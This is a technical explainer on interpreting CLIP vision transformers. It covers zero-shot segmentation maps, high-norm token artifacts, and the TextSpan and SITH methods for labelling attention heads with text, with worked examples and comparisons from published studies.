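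ConceptAttention takes its maps from Flux, a model that generates images from text, so its scores are evidence about Flux's representations, not CLIP's. It still outperforms the 2023 map when a picture contains several objects. On 1,449 pictures from Pascal VOC, where the method has to pick the right label for each patch, it reached an mIoU of 51.39, compared with 38.10. *RefAM* (2025) has since scored higher than ConceptAttention on both ImageNet-Segmentation and the single-object part of Pascal VOC.

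### Zero-shot segmentation in 2026

Current segmentation research sets a harder task, labelling every pixel from a list of up to 847 classes. *CorrCLIPv2* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on ten such benchmarks. Unmodified CLIP had an average mIoU of 8.3. The best method that used only CLIP, with a modified last layer, reached 38.0, and *CorrCLIPv2* reached 51.0. On 22 further datasets, including medical and satellite images, *CorrCLIPv2* averaged 43, six points more than the best system trained on labelled outlines. *Looking Beyond the Window* (2026) reports an average of 44.0 on its own selection of benchmarks, without adjusting settings for each dataset.

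These systems now segment images better than the 2023 map, partly by changing CLIP. *CorrCLIPv2* replaces the last layer's attention pattern, removes that layer's MLP, and adds object masks and visual features from other models. It also looks up similar objects in a store built from about 118,000 unlabelled images. The 2023 map's scores are terms in the original model's own sum, so they show how that model arrived at an embedding, which *CorrCLIPv2*'s output does not. In 2024 the research group behind the 2023 map built segmentation maps from single neurons.

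### Why the map locates tokens and not pixels

Because earlier attention layers mix information between patches, a token can make its square bright with evidence from elsewhere in the picture.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a cat in a dark cage, whose representation may end up closer to "fence" than to "cat". A heatmap for "fence" could then highlight the cat. To test how much mixing information between patches matters, they controlled which patches could exchange information in CLIP's last layer. Segmentation improved greatly when patches drew only on others of the same class, and got worse again when they also drew on patches from other classes, even very similar ones. In their full system, limiting attention to object masks raised mIoU on one version of Pascal VOC from 48.1 to 66.7. This works only in the last layer, because earlier layers need information from the whole image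 to form concepts.

Erasing pixels is a more direct check because it changes the image itself. The 2023 map did well in the erasure test by Bousselham and colleagues, which is evidence that its bright tokens usually lie over pixels that matter, though not a guarantee for any single patch.

### High-norm tokens and false bright spots

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of tokens in large vision transformers have vectors roughly ten times as long as the others and carry very little information about their own patch. These high-norm tokens mostly appear in uniform background, where a patch looks like its neighbours. The researchers studied them most closely in DINOv2, a successor to DINO, and found similar artifacts in OpenCLIP.

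Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on individual tokens to find out what information they contain. A model could identify an ordinary token's position in the picture 41.7% of the time, but a high-norm token's position only 22.8% of the time. High-norm tokens held more information about the whole picture. On a dataset of car models, a classifier was right 85.2% of the time when it saw one high-norm token, compared with 10.8% for one ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store global information.

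The class token attends strongly to these tokens, so a patch of empty sky can get a high score for "dog". The score correctly records which token the contribution came through, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that CLIP saw a dog in the sky. Subtracting the average map may not remove this high score, because the information stored in these tokens is specific to each picture.

Finding high-norm tokens requires a cutoff, and no single value suits every model. Darcet and colleagues used a norm of 150 for DINOv2, while later work on OpenCLIP used 75. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead takes the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model. That rule adapts to the model's scale, but it selects 2% of tokens even in a model that has no outliers.

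Darcet and colleagues removed the artifacts by training models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. The network then stores its global information in these tokens, but the model has to be retrained from scratch. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) avoided retraining in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*. In an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, they traced the high-norm tokens to a small set of MLP neurons, fewer than ten of which stood out in layer 6. They added one empty token, copied each of these neurons' highest activation to it, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. Zero-shot accuracy stayed at 71.3%. Setting the neurons to zero without adding the token lowered accuracy by about 20%, so the model depends on the stored information.

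Jiang and colleagues also tested the effect on OpenCLIP's last-layer attention maps, using the same 4,276 ImageNet pictures. mIoU rose from 34.7 to 40.0 and mAP from 79.2 to 82.1, while pixel accuracy fell from 76.0 to 74.2. They did not repeat the test with the 2023 map, which also depends on attention weights but combines them with the content of the tokens.

Kazmierczak and colleagues leave the model unchanged and clean each head's map before weighting and summing the maps. They apply a median filter, which removes isolated bright spots by replacing each patch's score with the median of the 3 by 3 block around it. Their complete method raised mIoU from 57.14 to 60.22, but it also gives more weight to heads that respond to the object than to its context, so the filter alone may account for only part of the gain. The filter can also erase a real object that covers only one or two patches.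 Because the filter discards part of each score, the filtered maps no longer add up to the patches' share of the match between image and text.

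## Labelling an attention head with text by running it on images

The heatmaps for single heads relied on 60 descriptive texts for each late head, which Gandelsman and colleagues found with an algorithm they named TextSpan. TextSpan takes one head's contributions to many image embeddings and searches a fixed pool of texts for those that best describe how the contributions differ between images. Using differences removes any constant vector that the head adds to every embedding, which reduces the effect of the modality gap.

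### Explained variance and the greedy search

Let $c_1, \dots, c_K$ be one head's contributions for $K$ images and $c_{\text{avg}}$ their average. Each text in the pool defines a text direction in the joint space. TextSpan looks for a set $\mathcal{T}$ of $m$ texts that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

$$V_{\text{explained}}(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - c_{\text{avg}})\big\|^2$$

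The projection $\text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keeps only the part of a vector that a weighted sum of the chosen text embeddings can reproduce. The formula therefore measures how much that part of the head's output varies between images.

Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to find the directions along which data vary most, gives an exact solution to a similar problem because it can use any direction. TextSpan is limited to the directions in its pool, and no formula gives the best subset. A computer cannot try every subset either, because a pool of 3,498 texts contains about 4 × 10¹⁵ different sets of five and about 10¹³⁰ sets of 60.

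TextSpan searches greedily, picking the text that looks best at each step and never revising an earlier choice. This is fast but can miss the best set. For example, a text that mixes two properties may be picked first even though two simpler texts would together explain more.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on $K$ images and store the head's contribution to each embedding.
2. Embed every text in the pool and project the embeddings onto the space that the head's contributions span. This discards whatever part of a text the head cannot express. Call the results $r_1, \dots, r_M$.
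3. For each text, compute the dot product of $r_j$ with every contribution, and then the variance of these $K$ numbers. Pick the text with the highest variance and call its vector $r^*$.
4. Remove the direction of $r^*$ from all contributions and all texts:

$$c_k \leftarrow c_k - \frac{\langle c_k, r^*\rangle}{\|r^*\|^2}\,r^*, \qquad r_j \leftarrow r_j - \frac{\langle r_j, r^*\rangle}{\|r^*\|^2}\,r^*$$

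5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list has $m$ texts.

Without step 4, a head that responds to red might get the list "red", "crimson", "scarlet". Removing the direction of "red" lowers the scores of "crimson" and "scarlet" to almost zero, so the next pick has to describe some other variation.

### A worked example

Suppose the joint space has two dimensions and a head's contributions to four images, after subtracting their average, are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The pool has three texts.

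| Text | Embedding | Variance in round 1 | What is left after removing "red" | Variance in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0) | 4.5 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| "round" | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| "red ball" | (0.8, 0.6) | 3.06 | (0, 0.6) | 0.18 |

The dot products of "red" with the four contributions are 3, −3, 0 and 0. Their mean is zero, so the variance is the average of their squares, (9 + 9) / 4 = 4.5. For "red ball" the dot products are 2.4, −2.4, 0.6 and −0.6, which gives a variance of 3.06. "Red" has the higher variance, so it is chosen in the first round. It explains 4.5 of the total variance of 5, or 90%.

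Removing "red" turns the contributions into (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The remainders of "round" and "red ball" now point in the same direction, so either text would explain all the remaining variance. TextSpan still scores them differently because it does not rescale the remainders to equal length. The remainder of "red ball" has length 0.6, so it scores 0.6² × 0.5 = 0.18. "Round" scores 0.5, so TextSpan picks it.

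This preference usually helps, since a text that is only about roundness is a better label for roundness than one that also mentions a colour. It also means step 3 does not always choose the text that would raise the explained variance most, because it can choose a long leftover that points in a slightly wrong direction over a short one that points in exactly the right direction.

If the pool did not contain "round", TextSpan would pick "red ball" second. The list "red", "red ball" would explain 100% of the variance, as "red", "round" does, but a reader would probably conclude that the head detects red balls. Each text after the first describes the head only through what it adds to the texts above it.

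The variance also does not depend on sign. In the example, the head moves one embedding toward "red" and another away from it by the same amount, compared with the average. A text can therefore appear on the list mainly because the head moves some embeddings away from it.

### Choosing the texts and the images

For their main pool, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short, general descriptions of photographs that each mention one characteristic. They noticed patterns in the results, such as colours and letters, and asked for more examples of those, so properties they didn't notice got no extra sentences. The final pool had 3,498 sentences. The second round of requests affects which heads get lists of texts with a common theme, because a head can be labelled with five texts about letters only if the pool contains at least five.

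They compared this pool with three others, and Gentile and colleagues later compared it with larger vocabularies.

| Pool | Entries | Content |
|---|---|---|
| General descriptions | 3,498 | ChatGPT sentences such as "A photo with the letter V" |
| Class-specific descriptions | 28,767 | ChatGPT sentences about each ImageNet class that leave out its name |
| Common words | 3,498 | The most frequent English words in a large Google corpus |
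| Random vectors | 3,498 | No text, used as a control |
| Vocabulary of Bhalla and colleagues | 15,000 | Frequent single words and two-word phrases from LAION captions |
| WordNet | 153,000 | A lexical database of English |
| ConceptNet 5.5 | 1.35 million | A multilingual network of general knowledge |

A larger vocabulary can capture finer differences in meaning. Gentile and colleagues note that the 15,000-entry vocabulary leaves out any entry whose embedding is very close to another's, which can remove the distinction between "cherry red" and "scarlet red". The 3,498 sentences are even coarser because most summarise a whole scene.

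The number of texts, $m$, depends on the purpose. Gandelsman and colleagues used 10 to 60 texts to rebuild a head's output, but printed only the first five for each head, which leave much of the output undescribed. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, measured several large vision transformers on 80,000 ImageNet pictures and found that the first principal component explains on average only about 10% of a head's variance in the late layers. No single text can explain more than the first principal component does, so five texts can explain at most about half of the variance in a typical late head.

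The researcher also chooses the images. ImageNet is the usual choice because it is large and varied, but most of its pictures show a single main object. TextSpan can find only properties that vary within the image set. If every picture were taken in daylight, a head that separates day from night would produce nearly constant output, and its list of descriptions would name some other property.

TextSpan outputs a list of texts for each head, but *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) points out that it does not assign a concept label. A person reads the list and chooses a name, such as "letters" or "colours". *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) automates this step by showing ChatGPT five heads that people have named and asking it to name the rest. The name summarises a list that is already a summary of the head, and it can sound more certain than the list justifies.

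### How well the texts rebuild the embedding

Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each late head's output that 60 texts can express and replaced all other terms with their averages. This lowered ViT-L/14's ImageNet accuracy from 75.25% to 72.77%.

The texts probably account for only part of this 2.48-percentage-point loss, since averaging the MLP terms alone causes a loss of 1.13 points. But the result is weak evidence that the labels are worded correctly, because a head's output in this model can vary along only about 64 directions, and 60 texts span nearly all of that space.

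Smaller lists are a harder test of the pool, because ten texts can cover only a few of the head's directions and must cover the most important ones. The ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than common words or random vectors at every list size from 10 to 60. Their advantage over random vectors shows that the sentences point in directions that matter more to the heads than arbitrary ones.

The class-specific pool did even better with few texts per head, but at 60 texts per head the two ChatGPT pools were about equal. The class-specific pool has eight times as many sentences to choose from. ChatGPT also wrote them for the same 1,000 classes that the test uses, so part of the advantage may not carry over to other pictures.

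### The link to matching pursuit

TextSpan closely resembles matching pursuit, a signal-processing method from 1993 that approximates a signal by repeatedly picking the best-fitting item from a fixed dictionary and subtracting it. Orthogonal matching pursuit also refits all the items chosen so far after each pick. The simultaneous version, published in 2006, chooses one shared list of items for many signals at once. In TextSpan, the signals are a head's contributions to different images and the dictionary is the text pool.

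Basile and colleagues proved in 2024 that simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit and TextSpan pick the same texts in the same order when given the same dictionary and selection rule. The algorithms seem to differ in step 4. TextSpan removes the chosen direction from both the contributions and the texts, whereas matching pursuit leaves the texts unchanged and refits the contributions to all the texts chosen so far.

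The scores agree because the remaining contributions are perpendicular to every chosen text. In the worked example, the contributions left after removing "red" are (0, 1), (0, −1) and two zero vectors. The full embedding of "red ball", (0.8, 0.6), has dot products of 0.6 and −0.6 with the first two, and so does its leftover, (0, 0.6). The "red" part of the text is multiplied by zeros, so removing it doesn't change the scores.

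TextSpan and matching pursuit still differ in two ways in practice. TextSpan first projects the pool onto the space of the head's outputs, though one can also do this before matching pursuit. TextSpan also selects from the pool by the variance of the dot products, while matching pursuit uses the sum of their absolute values.

The selection rule can change the result. Under the sum of absolute values, "red" scores 3 + 3 = 6 in the first round of the example and "red ball" scores 2.4 + 2.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 6, so they tie instead of "red" winning clearly. Squaring gives more weight to the few images on which a head's output is large, while absolute values give more weight to texts that fit many images moderately well. The sum of absolute values also counts a constant contribution unless the researcher subtracts the average first.

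The link also let Basile and colleagues check how much of a TextSpan list comes from a single direction. They took only the first principal component of each late head, described it with five texts chosen by orthogonal matching pursuit, and compared these with TextSpan's five. For the letters head, L22H8, the two lists were almost five standard deviations more similar than TextSpan's texts are to the pool in general, so the head's name comes largely from one direction. That head's second component produced two texts about letters, along with texts about Monument Valley, a fantasy world and a labyrinth. For other heads the two lists had little in common, so their roles appear to be spread over several directions.

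Much of the same team then applied the method to models that generate text. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) replaced the text pool with the language model's own vocabulary, in which every word or word fragment has a vector. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) presents this version as related to TextSpan. For one head of Mistral-7B, matching pursuit returned "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English". A simpler method, which collects the best-matching words for each input, returned a more repetitive list because it never removes a direction: "American" twice, "Americans", "America" and "California".

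In 2025, Basile and colleagues also started from a concept and searched for the heads that represent it. They restricted the vocabulary to words for one concept, such as colours, and ranked the heads by how much of their variance those words explained. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that writes captions for images, they reversed the sign of the output of the 16 highest-ranked heads. Colour words in the captions fell to 18% of their usual number. Choosing 16 heads with the simpler method reduced colour words only to 76%, and random heads from the same layers did not reduce them. This is evidence that the procedure finds heads the model uses for a concept, although these heads were in a language model and not in CLIP. The ranking depends on the word list, and an incomplete list can favour the wrong heads.

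### Where the labels go wrong

A concept missing from the pool is the hardest failure to notice, because TextSpan always returns the requested number of texts. Gentile and colleagues give the example of nudity and violence, which CLIP has directions for but none of the 3,498 sentences describe. TextSpan would therefore label a head that tracks violence with the nearest harmless scenes. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some heads without a clear role may respond to a property that no sentence in the pool describes.

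Adding more candidate texts solves only part of the problem. Gentile and colleagues reran TextSpan with ConceptNet's 1.35 million entries and asked an AI model to rate how well the texts matched the images. They still found the explanations coarser than those from their own method, which describes individual directions within a head. The comparison favours their method because one direction is easier to describe than a whole head, but it shows that a list for a whole head can miss finer structure even when the pool of texts is large.

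In the 2023 results for layer 20, at least 12 of the 16 heads have a place among their first five texts, though most of these lists have no geographical theme. L20H0, for example, lists Hungary, New England and the English countryside alongside a futuristic technological concept and playful siblings. Similarly, L21H7 has a pin, a thimble, a bookmark, a pen and "Picture taken in Rwanda". In layer 22, by contrast, only two of the first 14 heads have any places in their top five.

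A likely reason is that the embedding of a place name combines landscape, climate, buildings and people, so it overlaps with many kinds of variation and keeps some length after the algorithm removes other directions, like "red ball" in the example. One place name in a mixed list is poor evidence that a head encodes location. The evidence is better for L21H11, because all five of its texts are places, from the Arizona desert to Seoul. A separate test is needed to decide how much agreement within a list is enough.

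Labels can also change between runs. The 2024 *ResiDual* study applied TextSpan to the same model with the same 3,498 sentences and published the lists for several heads. For L22H8, all five texts match the 2023 list, in a slightly different order. For L21H11, three of the five match, and the other two are again places. For L20H8, only "Vibrant urban energy" appears in both lists. Galápagos, Norway and "A skirt" have replaced Rioja, Borneo and the Icelandic glaciers. The cause may be a different sample of images or a detail of the implementation. The label "letters" still fits L22H8 after the rerun, but any label for L20H8 probably would not.

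Changing the kind of image has a larger effect. Basile and colleagues compared each head's principal components on ImageNet with those on 13 other image sets, including satellite photographs, house numbers and random noise. Heads in the first layers varied along almost the same directions on every image set. The similarity fell with depth, and in the last layers only a few heads per image set stayed close to their ImageNet directions. These tended to be heads whose specialty matched the images. L22H7, whose texts describe seasons, was among them on image sets with a lot of scenery, and L23H10, the counting head, was among them on two sets of digits.

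L22H11, by contrast, has ImageNet texts that include "A charcoal gray color" and "Sepia-toned photograph", and its directions changed greatly on a set of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet classes. A colour head's output varies little across sketches without colour, so TextSpan would have to build its list from whatever variation is left. The matrix that determines what the head can output is the same for both image sets, so a researcher who wants labels that don't depend on the choice of images can start from that matrix.

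## Labelling an attention head with text from its weights

In March 2026, Gentile and colleagues introduced SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), which splits a head's value-output matrix into 64 directions and describes each one with a few words or phrases, without running the model on images. Each head therefore gets 64 short lists of texts instead of the single list that TextSpan produces.

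### Splitting the matrix into read and write directions

The value-output matrix $W_{VO}$ determines what information a head takes from the tokens it attends to, but not which tokens it attends to. It is the product of two smaller matrices. In ViT-L/14, the value matrix compresses each token from 1,024 numbers to 64, and the output matrix expands those 64 numbers back to 1,024. So although the product has more than a million entries, the head's output can vary along at most 64 directions, whatever the image shows.

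Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to factor a matrix, finds these directions. It rewrites what the head takes from a token $z$ as a sum of 64 terms:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{64} \sigma_j\,\langle z, u_j\rangle\, v_j$$

The head responds to the token's component along the read direction $u_j$ by adding a multiple of the write direction $v_j$ to the class token. The singular value $\sigma_j$ sets the strength of this response. Every direction has length 1, the read directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the write directions. The terms are ordered from largest to smallest $\sigma_j$, and no other sum of five such terms approximates the whole matrix better than the first five.

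Suppose the first term has a strength of 3. A token whose dot product with $u_1$ is 2 makes the head add $6v_1$, while a token whose dot product is −1 makes it add $-3v_1$, which points the opposite way. A write direction is therefore an axis with two ends, and a label such as "red" describes only one of them. SVD does not determine which end is positive, because flipping the signs of both $u_j$ and $v_j$ leaves the term unchanged.

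SVD also cannot separate two directions of equal strength. If $\sigma_1 = \sigma_2$, rotating $v_1, v_2$ within their plane and $u_1, u_2$ within theirs by the same angle gives an equally valid decomposition with different labels. When two strengths are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the directions in the same way, so it is safer to read their labels together.

SVD's directions are not guaranteed to match concepts, because they are always perpendicular to each other and a model's directions for related concepts, such as *red* and *orange*, need not be. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) uses a toy model and theorems to examine when a match should occur, and confirms the resulting predictions in the language models GPT-2 and Pythia. Several concepts can each match their own singular vector only if the concepts' directions are nearly perpendicular.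 For CLIP, the evidence for a match comes from the word lists themselves.

### Three ways to put a direction into words

A write direction has 1,024 numbers, so Gentile and colleagues pass it through the final layer normalization and the projection to get a vector in the joint space. To reduce the modality gap, they subtract the average image embedding from this vector and the average text embedding from each candidate text. They compute the image average on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned images. SITH therefore uses images only for this average, not to find the directions. Subtracting the average image embedding is only a rough correction, because a write direction is not the embedding of an image.

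The candidate labels are the entries of ConceptNet. The simplest method is to pick the entries closest to the direction, but this works poorly if no single entry fits. A direction for "a red apple" might get only "apple" or only "red", and the next-closest entries tend to repeat the first.

Non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit (NNOMP) instead approximates the direction with a weighted sum of word embeddings. It works like orthogonal matching pursuit, a method closely related to TextSpan, but allows no negative coefficients. The sum comes closer to the direction, but the list of words can be hard to read because each new word is chosen to fit the part still unexplained and may be unrelated to the words before it.

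Gentile and colleagues change only the picking rule. Their algorithm, Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (COMP), gives each candidate word $w$ the score

$$\text{score}(w) = \langle r, w\rangle + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\langle w, s\rangle$$

Here $r$ is the remainder and $S$ is the set of words chosen so far. The first term is the score NNOMP uses. The second is the candidate's average similarity to the words in $S$, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. A higher $\lambda$ gives lists whose words are more similar to each other but reproduce the direction less accurately. With $\lambda = 0$, COMP is the same as NNOMP. The first word chosen is always the one closest to the direction, because $S$ is still empty.

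For example, suppose COMP has already picked "red", and the candidates are "scarlet" and "telephone":

| Candidate | Match with the remainder | Similarity to "red" | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "scarlet" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| "telephone" | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

NNOMP would pick "telephone" and COMP "scarlet". The choice switches at a $\lambda$ of about 0.07.

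Unlike SITH, TextSpan avoids near-synonyms, which makes sense because each of its lists has to cover a whole head. A SITH list covers only one direction, so several near-synonyms are a sign that the direction has a clear meaning.

### What the lists look like

These four directions come from the last four layers of the OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, with $\lambda = 0.3$ and five words each. The numbers are the coefficients of the words in the sum.

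| Head | Direction | Words and coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| L23H8 | 1st | pink red (0.314), red telephone (0.157), red and white factors (0.150), scarlet reds (0.147), red background (0.137) |
| L22H7 | 1st | late december (0.190), winterwear (0.183), barren trees in winter (0.173), winter buds (0.155), winter in valley (0.138) |
| L21H11 | 4th | ocean beach (0.133), surf culture (0.117), sandiego (0.112), catalina island (0.107), southern california (0.021) |
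| L20H4 | 1st | two girls (0.212), doublepack (0.207), two combatants (0.190), comedy duos (0.167), two credit cards (0.161) |

The lists for L22H7 and L21H11 agree with TextSpan's but are more specific, describing winter instead of seasons in general and the coast of southern California instead of places in general. The list for L20H4 includes two girls, two fighters and two credit cards, which have little else in common, so the direction appears to encode the number two.

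The coefficients are not percentages, and a word with a low coefficient can still fit well. "Southern california" sums up its list better than any other entry but has the lowest coefficient, probably because San Diego, Catalina Island and the beach had already covered most of what it could add.

Other lists are less coherent. Gentile and colleagues describe L23H0 as a head for materials, and its third write direction is clearly about leather, but its fourth combines "comforting drink", "paramount titles", "steel wines" and "stainless iron", which they summarise as "steel + drink". One list for L22H3 puts "iliotibial band", a strip of tissue in the thigh, next to "dress and skirts". The algorithm has over a million entries to choose from, so it can always find some phrase whose embedding happens to point in the right direction.

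Read directions are also labelled with lists of text. For the strongest pair in L22H2, Gentile and colleagues give "gogglebox" (0.173), "cleaning living room" (0.171) and "hotel suite" (0.161) on the reading side, and "outdoor concert" (0.194) and "park near mall entrance" (0.192) on the writing side. In L23H8, one pair is labelled yellow on the reading side and blue on the writing side. Taken literally, this would mean that a yellow token moves the embedding toward blue, which would be odd for a head that helps CLIP recognise colours. Labels on the reading side are also less accurate than those on the writing side. The pair is therefore good evidence that the head handles colour, but weak evidence that yellow tokens move the embedding toward blue.

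### Fidelity and coherence

Gentile and colleagues compared the three labelling methods on fidelity and coherence, using lists of 5, 10, 20 and 50 words. Fidelity is the cosine similarity between the original direction and the one rebuilt from the words. Coherence is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words fit together.

| Method | Fidelity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Closest words | Low, and longer lists barely improve it | High |
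| NNOMP | High | Low, even with five words |
| COMP | Close to NNOMP | Between the other two |

Even the best reconstructions are far from exact. In Gentile and colleagues' plots for the last four layers, average fidelity stays below 0.7 for every method and word pool, even with 50 words. A cosine of 0.7 means the words account for about half of the direction's squared length. ConceptNet gave higher fidelity than the three smaller pools they tried, no doubt partly because a larger pool offers more directions to choose from.

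Both scores rise toward the last layer. Gentile and colleagues suggest that this is because earlier layers encode simpler visual features, for which ConceptNet has few words, and because the final projection is made for the last layer's output, so it translates directions from earlier layers less accurately. The second reason would also explain why read directions score slightly lower than write directions, since read directions apply to tokens that the layer has not yet updated.

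To test whether the missing part matters, Gentile and colleagues replaced the singular vectors of layer 23 with their reconstructions and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and on collections of cars, flowers and pets. The loss in accuracy was negligible. They conclude that the words capture the useful content, and that the remainder is probably noise or information that can't be put into words.

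The accuracy test supports using the reconstructions as substitutes in classification, but it cannot show that a list of five words completely describes a direction. Zero-shot classification compares the image embedding only with texts, and a sum of text embeddings is likely to preserve the part of a direction that those comparisons use. Visual detail that no class name mentions could be lost without affecting the score. The test was also less demanding because it changed only one of the 24 layers.

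### What fine-tuning changes

SITH needs only a model's weights, so it can compare a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) without test images. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned the value and output matrices in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 for ten epochs on one of three datasets: Flowers 102, Oxford Pets or the bird dataset CUB-200. They repeated this with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them.

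They first asked whether the write directions had moved, using a measure adapted from the 2024 *ResiDual* study by Basile and colleagues. The measure pairs each old direction with a new one, at each step taking the pair with the highest value of

$$s_n = |\langle v^{\text{pre}}, v^{\text{ft}}\rangle|\;\sigma^{\text{pre}}\sigma^{\text{ft}}$$

where "pre" and "ft" mark the model before and after fine-tuning. The absolute value is there because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. The pairs' scores then combine into one number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the two sets of directions match perfectly. Strong directions count for more than weak ones.

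Gentile and colleagues found that the directions stayed nearly the same on all three datasets, with both ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (October 2026), a study of fine-tuned CLIP models, reports a similar result. On the Charts task, the spaces spanned by the eight strongest directions before and after tuning had an overlap of 0.9993.

Such stability makes the new weights a poor place to look for what the model learned. Both studies therefore subtract the old matrix from the new one and decompose the difference. *Task Singular Vectors* (2025) had introduced the singular vectors of such differences as a way to compress fine-tuned models and study how tasks interfere when models are merged. When Gentile and colleagues labelled these vectors with COMP, the words matched the training data:

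| Fine-tuning data | Words for the change in weights |
|---|---|
| Flowers 102 | alpine flowers, oriental photinia, camelia flower |
| Oxford Pets | english bulldog, bordeaux mastiff, egyptian mau |
| CUB-200 | black catbird, red legged tinamous, chiffchaff |

A language model judged most of the vectors relevant to the new task, but a vector needed only one relevant word out of five, and for the flower data any word about nature counted. ConceptNet has many words for plants and animals, so the share of relevant vectors needs to be compared with the share for the original weights. The specific names are better evidence, because dog and cat breeds are unlikely to turn up by chance in the model trained on pets.

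Gentile and colleagues take the two results together to mean that fine-tuning mainly reweights existing directions instead of learning new ones. The stability result alone does not establish this, since any small change to the weights would leave the strong directions nearly in place. *Singular Value Few-shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) provides more direct support. It introduced *CLIP-SVD*, which trains only the singular values of CLIP's matrices and keeps the directions fixed. CLIP-SVD adjusts 0.04% of the model's parameters, yet it outperformed earlier adaptation methods across 11 datasets of natural images and 10 of biomedical ones. Reweighting can therefore be enough to adapt CLIP, though ordinary fine-tuning may work differently.

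Language models can show the reverse pattern. *Diffract* studied models trained further on mathematics, code and other specialised text, and found that they adapted mainly through changes in their singular vectors, while their singular values hardly changed. The stable directions in CLIP are therefore not a general rule for transformers, and may depend on the short training and narrow tasks.

### When to use weights and when to use activations

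Weights show what a head can write, and activations show what it does write on given images. For one picture, the amount that a head adds to the class token along write direction $j$ is

$$a_j = \sigma_j\sum_{i=0}^{256}\alpha_i\,\langle z_i, u_j\rangle$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$ and $z_i$ is the token after normalization. SITH supplies $\sigma_j$ and the two directions, but the sum depends on the picture. Suppose one direction has a strength of 5 and another a strength of 2. If the sums are 0.1 and 1.5, the head writes 0.5 along the first and 3 along the second, so the weaker direction contributes six times as much. A direction that ranks first in the weights may hardly matter for the pictures a researcher cares about.

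Labelling a head from its weights is better when no suitable set of images exists, or when gaps in the available images could bias the labels. For example, SITH would give L23H8 the same colour labels even if a researcher had only black-and-white sketches. Gentile and colleagues also located directions for nudity and violence without collecting such pictures. Each direction has its own strength, so they could edit the model by weakening one direction without disabling the whole head.

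Activations are needed to explain a particular picture, draw a heatmap, or measure how much a head matters on a dataset. A researcher can also combine the two approaches by taking the directions and labels from the weights, running the model on the images of interest, and computing $a_j$ to see which of the 64 directions the head uses.

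## Deciding whether a head specializes in one property

Both labelling methods return texts for every head, even those without a clear role. Calling a head "the letters head" makes the stronger claim that its output varies mainly with the letters in a picture, across more than one kind of picture. Some late heads in ViT-L/14 come close to meeting that standard, but others clearly do not.

### Heads with one theme and heads with several

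The table below combines text lists from Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) with scores from *Pruning the Paradox* (2025), which reran TextSpan on the same model. The score is the number of a head's five texts that fit its label, according to three language models. The 2025 paper lists the heads that scored 5, 3, and 0 or 1, so any head it doesn't list must have scored 2 or 4.

| Property | Head | Some of its 2023 texts | Score out of 5 |
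|---|---|---|---|
| Places | L21H11 | Arizona desert, Cyprus, Seoul | 5 |
| Letters | L22H8 | the letters V, F, D, T and X | 5 |
| Shapes | L22H1 | semicircular arch, isosceles triangle, oval | 5 |
| Textures | L22H0 | pointillism, woven basket, houndstooth | 5 |
| Animals | L22H6 | soaring birds, dogs, a dragonfly | 5 |
| Counting | L23H10 | six subjects, four people, the number fifteen | 2 or 4 |
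| Colours | L22H11 | charcoal gray, sepia, red | 2 or 4 |
| Everyday scenes | L22H2 | home interior, subway station, street | 2 or 4 |
| Mixed | L21H3 | timekeeping mechanism, Andorra, sports challenge | 2 or 4 |
| Mixed | L21H12 | grainy old film, a laptop, a mountain retreat | 3 |

More than one head can specialize in the same property. The lists for L21H0, L21H9 and L22H10 also contain only colours and tones. L22H10's colours are mostly bright (yellow, orange, pink), while L22H11's are mostly greys. The lists for L21H1 and L22H13 contain only places, as does the list for L21H11.

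The number of matching texts needed to identify a head's theme depends on how common that theme is in the text pool. Suppose a fifth of the pool described places and TextSpan picked texts at random. About 6% of heads, or three or four of the 64 late heads, would then get at least three places among their five texts. The chance that any of the 64 would get five places is only about 2%. L21H3's three places (Andorra, the Canadian lakes and the Namib Desert) are therefore weak evidence that it specializes in places, while L21H11's five are strong evidence. In practice the threshold should be somewhat higher, because place names tend to turn up in lists for heads of many kinds.

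### Check the head's address

Published head numbers are sometimes wrong. The main table of the 2023 paper identifies the texture head as L23H12, but the appendix lists the same five texts under L22H0. The appendix is probably right, because *Pruning the Paradox* labels L22H0 "Patterns" and gives it a full score, while L23H12 is not among its top-scoring heads.

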